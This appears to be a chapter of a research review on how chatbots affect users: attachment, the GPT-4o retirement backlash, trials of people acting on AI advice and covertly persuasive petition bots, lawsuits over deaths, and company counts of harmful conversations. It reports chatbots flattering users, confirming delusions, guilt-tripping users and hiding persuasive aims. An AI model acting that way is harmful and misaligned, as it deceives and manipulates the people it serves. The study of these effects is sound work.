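### Comfort without lasting benefit

Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness. In their own four-week trial, average loneliness fell very slightly, but so did time spent with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so they could not tell whether the chatbot or the holidays and season caused these changes.

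Kirk and colleagues measured mood just before and after each conversation. Warm versions left people 2.5 points more positive than cold ones on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank over the month. At the end, the warm and cold groups had the same emotional health, a combined measure of wellbeing, depression and anxiety. The margin of error was about 0.05 SD in either direction, so a sizeable average benefit or harm from warmth is unlikely. Warmth also had no clear effect on loneliness or social connection.

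People who spent the month discussing their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated politics. They were no worse off than people who had talked with the AI only once, which suggests that they missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. This second comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to the studies.

These averages come from the general population, so they could hide a real benefit to very lonely people and serious harm to a few people. They are also consistent with the comfort Cheng Yu found in her late-night conversations, since a conversation can help someone through a bad evening without changing how they feel a month later.

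### The removal of GPT-4o

When companies replace a model, they sometimes take away a chatbot that people are attached to. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then the default model for most ChatGPT users. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) found that the removal was the biggest single complaint on ChatGPT's Reddit forum. OpenAI promised on August 8 that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, according to a statement Willison reproduced. *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reported that Sam Altman announced the model's return on August 12.

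*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14. About 27 percent expressed a personal attachment to the model, and one person wrote that it had been "my safe haven". About 13 percent described relying on it for work, and some posts did both. Many users also objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice. Attachment therefore explains only part of the backlash.

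The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who posted publicly may have felt more strongly than others or exaggerated. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classified roughly 57,000 posts from the movement. About 15 percent were about users' experiences with GPT-4o, and many of the others were about issues such as trust in OpenAI and how it managed the change. These studies are good evidence that losing a chatbot can cause real distress, but they can't show how many users felt it.

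OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. This suggests that strong loyalty was rare, but the figure probably understates how many people would have preferred GPT-4o, because OpenAI had promised the choice only to paying subscribers. A campaign to save the model was still going in October, according to 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter had asked OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, so that users would not depend on the company to keep it available.

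Users have reacted similarly to changes in other services. Lai describes research on users of the companion app Replika, who reacted to the removal of erotic role-play in 2023 as if their companion had died. On July 15, 2026, at least two large Chinese platforms removed human-like characters that users had created, including Ai Rui. New national rules that forbid services to encourage emotional dependence took effect the same day. 姜 reports that some users tried to move their chat histories to other software, while others complained about the platforms or sued them.

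These episodes suggest a limit on how freely a company could exploit attachment. Users were attached to a particular character or model and quickly noticed when it changed. If a company made a much-loved companion promote a candidate, some users might see this as damage to the companion and blame the company, though a gradual change would be harder to notice.

### Do attached users adopt the chatbot's views?

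The closest evidence that repeated conversations with a companion chatbot might change users' beliefs comes from Kirk and colleagues, who asked participants whether AI is conscious. After a month, people who had used a warm chatbot that claimed to have feelings rated AI as 4.9 points more likely to be truly conscious than people who had used a cold one. A single conversation had no detectable effect. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious.

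Attachment may not have caused this shift. The team randomised the chatbot's behaviour, not users' attachment to it, and the chatbot's claims about its own feelings could have persuaded people even if they felt no bond with it. The warmer versions were also more sycophantic. In the team's tests, sycophancy scores rose from 37 percent in an extremely cold version to 89 percent in an extremely warm one, though both versions were outside the range used in the trial. The experiments on quarrels showed that agreement can strengthen users' beliefs, so what looks like an effect of warmth could be due to sycophancy.

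Half the participants in the same trial discussed UK policy with the AI, which argued in favour, and rated their support before and after each conversation. Comparing these ratings between the warm and cold versions would show whether a friendlier chatbot persuades people more, but the paper's main results don't include that comparison.

Yazan (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested the effect of an AI assistant's warmth in a single session. The assistant argued against experts' recommendations in a fictional scenario that none of the 407 participants knew anything about. People who trusted the assistant more were also more persuaded, but making it warmer did not increase persuasion through greater trust. This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which a friendly tone persuades people by gaining their trust. A single session provides little evidence about a bond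 that takes weeks to form.

Other evidence weakly supports the idea that rapport helps. In a small experiment reported in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), people discussed an issue with two AI agents, one of which tried to persuade both the person and the other agent. Opinions changed most when the conversation began with an icebreaker and the second agent let itself be persuaded. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism*, a paper on university students who use chatbots to study, argues that attachment can come before trust and make people more willing to rely on a chatbot's recommendations. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational.

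The covert trial by Velez and colleagues shows that weeks of ordinary use are not enough to make people adopt a chatbot's view. But participants mostly treated the chatbot as a tool, and the researchers measured trust in it rather than attachment to it.

A direct test would randomly assign people a warm or a cold chatbot for several weeks, then have both versions make the same argument on a subject the users had never discussed with them. The result is hard to predict. People often give a friend's opinion extra weight, but they also often disagree with friends, and someone who loves a chatbot for its support might resent it for arguing.

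Attachment could also affect what people do without changing their opinions. Someone who returns to the same chatbot every evening with a problem will get a lot of advice from it. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, participants became more willing to act on a chatbot's advice over five days.

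## People who act on chatbot advice

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, asked people a few weeks after a 20-minute conversation with a chatbot whether they had followed its advice. About three quarters said they had (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The trial can't show how many of them would have done the same thing anyway, so the chatbot's influence may be smaller than that figure suggests.

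### Advice on health, work and relationships

The researchers recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults in July 2025. Participants chose health, careers or relationships, answered questions about their situation, and then talked with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned about one in nine to a control group that discussed a hobby, while the rest discussed a problem in their chosen area. Everyone was told that the advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution. About 95 percent answered a follow-up survey two to three weeks later.

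Of the people who discussed a personal problem, 75.6 percent said they followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of those who talked about a hobby. No group discussed a personal problem without getting advice, so this 16-point gap doesn't measure how much the advice changed people's behaviour. Someone who asks how to get fitter, for example, may already have planned to exercise more. However, participants were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that the chatbot sometimes gave them an idea they would not have had otherwise.

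The 75.6 percent figure may also be too high. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers. A chatbot can make many suggestions in 20 minutes, and someone who tried just one could fairly say they had followed its advice. When the team sorted the conversations by topic, 73.0 percent of people had followed advice on health, 70.5 percent on relationships and 64.8 percent on careers. All three rates are below the overall one, so the two calculations must cover different groups of people, and the true rate may be nearer 70 percent.

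People were slightly more likely to follow the chatbot's advice when it had their questionnaire answers and basic details (77.7 percent) than when it did not (73.6 percent). Participants were randomly assigned to the two versions, so the information probably caused the increase. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, personal information at first made people less receptive to advice, but that trial measured willingness to act rather than reported actions.

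### Serious problems and high stakes

People might reasonably take more care when a mistake would do more harm. To see whether they did, the team scored how severe each problem was, using the participant's own rating and an AI's reading of the conversation. The AI also rated how consequential the main piece of advice was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take.

Participants were most likely to follow advice about problems of intermediate severity. Those who called their problem very severe were least likely to follow it, but 62 percent of them still did. The stakes of the advice made no detectable difference, and more than 60 percent of people followed advice that the AI rated as high-stakes.

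Luettgau and colleagues have limited evidence for their conclusion that users follow advice just as readily when more is at stake. Advice with very high stakes was rare, and the team left seven people in that category off its chart because they were too few to give a reliable rate. People with more severe problems received advice with only slightly higher stakes (a correlation of 0.18), so someone in serious trouble may have followed low-stakes advice, such as phoning a friend. The researchers also could not ethically assign stakes at random, and people with serious problems may differ from others in how readily they take advice.

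How well a chatbot justifies its advice seems to affect whether people follow it. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified.

The trial provides little evidence on whether people act on harmful advice, because the researchers blocked it. They trained a filter on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, and the software replaced any reply the filter flagged as harmful. The team checked the blocked replies by hand and found that those with potentially harmful advice made up 0.09 percent of everything the chatbot had written. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply.

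### No lasting gain in well-being

People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who discussed a hobby, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Between 6 and 8 percent of participants had got worse on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety, and the rates were similar in every group.

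People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who said they had not. But the same was true in the hobby group, so good advice about personal problems probably doesn't explain the difference. People who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow advice and start to feel better.

Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the conversations helped or hurt compared with no conversation. Three weeks is also a short time for some kinds of advice to help. Someone who applied for a better job in July might not have started it by the end of the month.

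### Signing a real petition

Direct records of what people did avoid the weaknesses of self-reports. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments in which 14,779 UK adults talked with chatbots for seven minutes on average. Most of the chatbots had instructions to get the participant to sign a real petition without revealing this aim. The petitions covered subjects such as electoral reform, the treatment of pigs on farms and police use of facial recognition. A control group discussed a neutral subject, such as recycling, with a chatbot.

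To sign the petition, participants had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it, and click a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. Because the researchers passed the details to the petition website without storing them, they probably could not check whether the names were real.

| Action | First experiment | Second experiment |
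|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed charity money to the organisation behind the petition | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of a cash bonus donated | +4.9 points | Not measured |

These are increases over the control group. The second experiment used newer models, different instructions and some different petitions, so it is unclear why its effect on signing was larger. The effects were smaller when people had to give up their own money or time. In the first experiment, the average donation rose by only 8 pence. Participants could also click a button up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation, and the chatbot added about two clicks. This increase in clicks depended on a single petition about child poverty.

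### Changed opinions and changed behaviour

The researchers also measured support for each petition before and after the conversation, and changes in opinion did not predict changes in behaviour. The first experiment tested 15 combinations of model and instructions. The combinations that raised support most were no better than the others at getting signatures (a correlation of 0.05). In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18, also too small to distinguish from zero.

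These correlations are very imprecise because the first experiment had only 15 groups and the second only eight. By a rough calculation, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5 in the first experiment and even higher in the second. The correlations also describe groups rather than individuals, so a person who came to support a petition may still have been more likely to sign it.

The results for factual arguments are stronger evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. Survey experiments had found that chatbots change opinions most when they supply many facts. In the second petition experiment, facts about the issue again changed opinions effectively, but they raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Helping people make a concrete plan to act raised it by 21.2 points. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies raised it the most,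 by 23.7 points.

One possible reason is that the chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. These supporters needed prompting more than persuasion, so a study that measured only opinions would have missed most of the effect on them. This may also be relevant to everyday chatbots, since people often ask for advice about something they already want to do.

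The experiments don't show whether a conversation gets more signatures than a written appeal, because no participants received a written appeal. The team reviewed other petition experiments, including ones on face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and found that its own effects were comparable or larger, but those studies used widely varying methods. The researchers also paid participants to chat, as in most survey experiments on persuasion. Still, a person has to agree only for a moment to sign a petition or pay a scammer.

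### Lawsuits over deaths and illness

In the most serious reports, people or their families blame a chatbot for a death or a severe illness. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy have sued OpenAI in California over her death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that prevented her seizures and kept her alive. They argue that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence.

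A Florida pastor who survived makes a similar claim in a lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off getting care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs.

Other suits concern suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. On October 16, 2026, the legal organisation Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. They accuse the company of negligence over the death of a 15-year-old and over harm to other people's mental health. They were less than two months old in early December, so a trial was probably still a long way off.

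A complaint sets out what a family believes happened and its legal claims, and it can also contain evidence that others can check. In the epilepsy case, a complete chat log could show whether ChatGPT wrote the schedule and what information it had about the patient. Medical and pharmacy records could help show whether she followed the schedule and whether the lower dose caused her death. It would be harder to establish what she would have done without ChatGPT, since she may already have decided to reduce her medication and asked only how. OpenAI could dispute any of these points.

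A chatbot's influence is even harder to establish in suicide cases. Someone who confides in a chatbot on the last night of their life is already in crisis, so the conversation alone doesn't show that the chatbot caused the crisis. A family might instead argue that better replies could have prevented the death. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) describes a parent's claim that ChatGPT did not do enough. Such a failure is plausible, because the chatbots in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied often neither discouraged self-harm nor pointed to outside help, although those logs can't show what would have saved a particular person.

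The lawsuits may produce better evidence than the complaints contain. A court can order a company to hand over full conversations and internal safety records, and each side's experts can challenge the other's account. A settlement would probably leave the question of cause open, because a company may pay for other reasons, such as avoiding a trial.

### When advice becomes manipulation

A person who follows a chatbot's advice relies on it, as a patient relies on a pharmacist. This is influence, but it isn't manipulation in itself, because the person asked for the advice and can reject it. Simon similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which bypasses those reasons by deceiving them.

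The advice may also be good. In two studies described in *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked chatbots' advice higher overall than the most popular human replies to the same kinds of questions on Reddit. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports Taha Choukhmane's finding that following AI advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to the recommendations of standard economic models. The advice had weaknesses, such as adjusting spending poorly after a change in income, but relying on it could still be sensible for someone who would otherwise guess.

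Bad advice is not always manipulative. If ChatGPT gave a patient a dangerous schedule because it misjudged the risk, that would be a serious error, and possibly negligence, but it would not involve deception or exploitation. The patient would suffer the same harm as if they had been manipulated, so a test for manipulation alone would miss some of the most dangerous advice.

Advice becomes manipulation when it works by hiding something that would matter to the user. Claude's recommendation to the Los Angeles voter was ordinary advice as far as anyone knows, because she had stated her aim and asked how to achieve it. If someone had secretly instructed Claude to favour Karen Bass, the same recommendation would have been manipulative, even if Bass really was her best choice. The shopping chatbots that concealed that they were set up to sell sponsored products are a clearer case of manipulation.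 A useful test is whether the user would still have trusted the advice after learning why the chatbot gave it.

Advice can also become manipulation if the chatbot or its operator uses false claims to get a result. Users can inspect the reasons a chatbot gives and still have no practical way of knowing which are true. In the debating experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

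A chatbot can manipulate someone with true statements too, by exploiting a weakness in their judgement. Companion apps that make users feel guilty for leaving are one example. Flattery could be another. In the advice trial, overall sycophancy did not predict whether people followed the advice, but in an exploratory analysis, people followed it more often when the chatbot flattered them. This is weak evidence, because the team looked at several kinds of sycophancy after finding no overall link, and people who attract flattery may also be more likely to take advice.

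One strategy in the petition experiments led people through increasingly specific commitments, from shared values to an explicit pledge, so that refusing to sign would seem inconsistent. Critics could call this exploitation, since it uses people's wish to appear consistent. Defenders could reply that human fundraisers use similar techniques and that most of the people who signed already supported the cause. The strategy raised signing by 20.6 points, only about four more than facts about the issue did, so most of the effect did not require that kind of pressure. But all the persuasive chatbots hid their purpose, which would make any of the strategies deceptive outside an experiment where participants had agreed to take part and later learned the truth.

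People also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Those who think it does would call a chatbot that flatters someone into leaving a job defective rather than manipulative, because nobody planned the result. Others define manipulation by how the influence works, so they could call the same conversation manipulative. The second view fits sycophancy better, since a company can unintentionally train a chatbot to exploit people's liking for praise. This disagreement matters less in court, where a family suing for negligence doesn't have to prove that the company intended to manipulate anyone.

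If many people relied on chatbots for advice, a dishonest company would have a better opportunity to influence them than the chatbot in the eight-week covert trial had. Someone who asks which treatment to try or which candidate to choose will probably read the answer and may be about to act on it. Nobody has measured how far users would follow advice that a company had secretly distorted over several weeks. Participants in Landes and colleagues' experiments rejected poorly justified advice, but a company could give good justifications for its distorted advice.

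## How common harmful conversations are across a whole service

Lawsuits and published chat logs show how badly a chatbot conversation can go, but not how often. OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to estimate the frequency on their own service by using software to read many conversations. Both found serious warning signs in well under 1 percent of cases, although on a service the size of ChatGPT that could still mean more than a million people a week. Neither company's figures show how many of those people a chatbot harmed.

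### Warning signs among ChatGPT users

According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first searched for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. The company gave its first estimates for three kinds of warning sign on October 27, 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*.

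| Sign | Share of users active in a week | People, at 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The last column uses the Australian Psychological Society's figure of more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Some people showed more than one sign, so the rows can't be added up. The total could be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the groups overlapped completely, to about 3 million, if they didn't overlap.

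OpenAI's rates are much lower when it counts messages instead of people. For example, 0.01 percent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, one seventh of the share of users who did, presumably because someone in a crisis also sends many ordinary messages. The same problem can look rare or common depending on whether the rate is per message, per conversation or per user.

OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, but it does not appear to have updated them since. In a later post, it reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases had improved by 39 percent on GPT-5.5 Instant. That figure measures the safety of the model's replies, not how many people need them.

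### Why most alarms can be false

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so companies use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Staff define each category with examples, and an AI model labels each conversation using those definitions. Staff then compare a sample of its labels with human judgements.

A classifier can miss a harmful conversation or flag a harmless one. When harmful conversations are rare, false alarms distort the count far more than misses do, because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones.

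Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations shows signs of a crisis, and that a classifier catches all of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Among a million conversations, it flags the 1,000 real cases and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. About 91 percent of the flagged conversations are false alarms, and the measured rate is about eleven times the true rate. The table shows how much the count improves with a better classifier.

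| Harmless conversations flagged | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Measured rate (true rate 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 999 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 100 | 9% | 0.11% |

Missing a tenth of the real cases would lower any of these counts by only 100. For this reason, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), a paper on counting posts that break a platform's rules, recommends watching false alarms at least as closely as missed cases. It adds that most false alarms in its own field were borderline posts and few were harmless, so even an inflated count may track a real problem.

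The inflation can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a model that searched 2,977 British police incident logs for signs that someone was vulnerable. It found some evidence of substance misuse in 12.8 percent of them. After people reviewed a sample and the researchers corrected for the model's errors, the estimate fell to 5.0 percent.

Researchers who know how often a classifier errs can correct the total without finding the individual mistakes. *AuAu* (2026), a test of political bias in language models, uses a standard formula:

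**true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of real cases caught − false-alarm rate)**

In the first row of the table, this gives (1.099% − 1%) ÷ (100% − 1%), or 0.1 percent, which is correct. But the formula is reliable only if the false-alarm rate is known very precisely. An estimate of 0.9 percent instead of 1 percent would have given a result of 0.2 percent, twice the true rate, and an estimate of 1.1 percent would have given a result below zero. Measuring the false-alarm rate this precisely requires checking many harmless conversations. Even a classifier that raised no false alarms in 3,000 of them could, by the usual statistical standard, have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.1 percent.

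OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. Its post doesn't give the false-positive rate or say whether the company corrected for it. The 560,000 people may therefore include many whom a clinician would not have flagged.

### What Anthropic counted in conversations with Claude

OpenAI counted signs of distress in users. In a study published in January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, counted conversations in which Claude's part in the exchange might lead a user astray. They call this "disempowerment potential" and divide it into three categories:

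- **Distorted beliefs.** The conversation could give the user a false picture of reality. In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user.
- **Distorted value judgements.** The user hands moral questions to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person. In a severe case, the user does this systematically.
- **Distorted actions.** The user lets Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages. In a severe case, this covers many decisions in several parts of the user's life.

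The team sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, first removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as most coding help, and left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" in every category. To protect privacy, researchers saw only the ratings and summaries of groups of similar conversations. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

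| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, and seldom by inventing facts. In most of these conversations the problem grew over time, much as it did in the chat logs of the 19 people who reported harm. In conversations about value judgements and actions, the problem more often stayed at the same level, as users kept returning for new verdicts or scripts.

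The rate varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development. Software conversations made up about 40 percent of the sample, which lowered the overall rate, so someone who mainly asks Claude about their marriage faces a much higher risk than that rate. Potential was also more common when the user was vulnerable, attached to Claude or dependent on it. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

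The 0.076 percent of conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs is close to OpenAI's 0.07 percent for psychosis and mania only by coincidence. OpenAI's figure is a share of weekly users and describes their condition, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Anthropic's is a share of conversations and depends on Claude's replies, and many of the beliefs involved would have had nothing to do with psychosis.

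### How accurate Anthropic's ratings are

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 English-language conversations on all seven of the study's scales, three for distortion and four for conditions such as vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.5 matched these labels exactly 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. That is good agreement for such subjective categories, but estimating how common the rare ones are requires closer agreement.

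The severe rating for distorted beliefs covers about 1,140 conversations. If Claude Opus 4.5 had wrongly given that rating to 1 percent of the 110,233 conversations it read, it would have produced about 1,100 of them. Moderate cases are about five times as common as severe ones, so wrongly rating a fifth of them as severe would add about 1,200. The published check is too small to rule out errors on this scale, though these calculations don't show that the classifier made them.

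One scale was meant to find users who treat Claude as an authority over them, for example by calling it "Master". It also mistakenly picked up users who had told Claude to call *them* "Master", and code containing comments such as "Problem solved, my master".

The study will also have missed some cases. In a separate test, the first filter wrongly discarded about 12 percent of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe in at least one category. The team examined each conversation alone, so it could not detect beliefs that grew over many separate chats. Sharma and colleagues say their results are not precise estimates.

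### Users who acted, and some who regretted it

The team also found that in 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Some users acted on it by cancelling subscriptions, ending relationships or preparing public announcements, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, so the user appeared to accept the distortion in roughly one in ten of these.

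In another 0.018 percent of conversations, or about 270, users had acted in a way that seemed to conflict with their own values. Typically they had sent a Claude-drafted message to a partner, a relative or someone they were attracted to, then came back to say they regretted it. The study's summaries, which paraphrase users to protect their privacy, include remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

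These figures are the closest to a count of harm, and Sharma and colleagues consider them a probable lower bound. Users may regret a message without telling Claude, and those who still believe a false theory have no reason to report harm. The team found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements in the main sample, but someone whose values had shifted might not notice.

False alarms could instead make the figures too high, because the team tested this part of the classifier on only a handful of examples. The team argues that a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations. This shows that false alarms were rare among all 1.5 million conversations, but not that they were rare among the 720 it flagged. If half of the 720 were mistakes, the false-alarm rate would still be only 0.024 percent. The published margin of error, from 0.045 to 0.052 percent, covers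 only chance differences in which conversations were sampled.

### What users thought of these conversations

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average in all three categories. The share fell below average when users had acted and shown signs of regret, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. Ratings can therefore help a company find advice that users regret, but they are a poor way to find false beliefs.

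This also raises the concern that training a chatbot on users' approval makes the problem worse, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. The team tested a preference model, a program that Anthropic uses in training to predict which replies people will prefer. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts that invited a distorting answer, and picked the reply the preference model scored highest. This did not much change how common distorting replies were. On these prompts, at least, training with the preference model would neither have made Claude worse nor corrected the problem.

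The study also uses rated conversations to track trends, because Anthropic keeps them for longer. In a sample of more than 500,000, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise also occurred within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it.

The sharp rise is weak evidence that Claude became more harmful. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the same time, but the increase continued gradually over several months. People may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems with Claude. Or users may have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations as the models made fewer simple mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

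### People who show signs and people who are harmed

People who show signs of a crisis in a chat may have been in crisis before they opened the app. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan, gets a helpline number and calls it would still count among the 1.2 million. To estimate how many people ChatGPT harmed, one would need to know how many showed signs, how many of them got a bad reply, and how many of those got worse because of it.

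OpenAI has estimated only the first. For the second, it reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent, but it did not give the rate itself. The rate could have fallen from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, or from 50 percent to 17.5 percent. The replies are also hard to judge, since the clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The company's figures provide no information about the third.

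The count also leaves out people who were harmed without showing any of these signs. The parents of the woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT gave her a dangerous schedule for reducing her medication. Such a conversation could have looked like an ordinary medical question.

Schizophrenia affects roughly 0.3 percent of people worldwide, and bipolar disorder, which causes mania, roughly 0.5 percent. If ChatGPT's 800 million users were typical, about 6.4 million of them would have one of these illnesses even if chatbots had no effect. The 560,000 who showed possible signs in a given week are fewer than a tenth of that number, so people who were already ill could account for all of them.

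That doesn't rule out an effect from ChatGPT. Most people with these illnesses are not having an acute episode in any given week, many would not mention it to a chatbot, and ChatGPT's users may be younger or healthier than average. A chatbot could also have worsened symptoms in people who were already ill, as doctors' notes suggest it did for most of the Vanderbilt patients. Bergson and colleagues found cases in about 1 in 7,700 mental health patients there, far below OpenAI's rate of 1 in 1,400 users in a single week. The gap is unsurprising because they counted only psychosis that a chatbot seemed to have worsened, while OpenAI counted any possible sign of a psychosis or mania emergency.

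Comparisons are harder for the other two signs. Surveys about suicidal planning usually cover the past year, while OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent covers a week. The yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.15 percent, if the same people showed signs every week, to 7.8 percent, if they were different people each week. Emotional reliance on a chatbot has no baseline from before chatbots existed. OpenAI's figure for it, also 0.15 percent, probably covers only the most intense cases, because it is far below the 4 percent of UK adults who turned to AI for company or support every day. OpenAI's definition includes people who seem attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, obligations or well-being.

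Companies could count harm more accurately by asking users, some weeks after a conversation, what they had done and whether they regretted it. Sharma and colleagues similarly propose interviews and studies that cover several conversations.

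## What manipulation tests measure, and the dispute over low reach

A company can count harmful conversations only after people start using a model. To catch severe dangers earlier, leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks they assess and the results that would make them hold a model back. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own that September.

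### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework graded models on four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removed persuasion and requires every tracked risk to meet five criteria. OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit the criteria but did not discuss each one, so the last column below is only a plausible reading.

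| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How persuasion fares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the AI's ability to severe harm | Probably meets it, since propaganda has helped cause mass violence before |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful, since most experiments measure opinions, which are a poor guide to actions |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Hard to meet |
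| Net new | Impossible with the tools of 2021 at that scale or cost | Mass posting fails, but private conversations with millions of people might pass |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can remedy it | Mixed, since opinions drift back but an election result stands |

OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways. It bans using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being. It also supports technical standards and state laws for recording where media came from. Such records could help people spot a fake image posted in public, but they would do little for a ChatGPT user, who already knows the replies come from an AI.

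Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, raised concerns. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risks.

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It defines the risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It sets capability tiers for the document's other three risks but not for manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

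That is reasonable for mass-posted propaganda, because the danger depends on what an operator does with the text and how many people see it. It is less convincing for private conversations. Monitoring can find harmful chats, but by then the model may already have hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's definition of severe harm also gives the example of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Harm spread across thousands of separate conversations could be just as large without producing such an incident.

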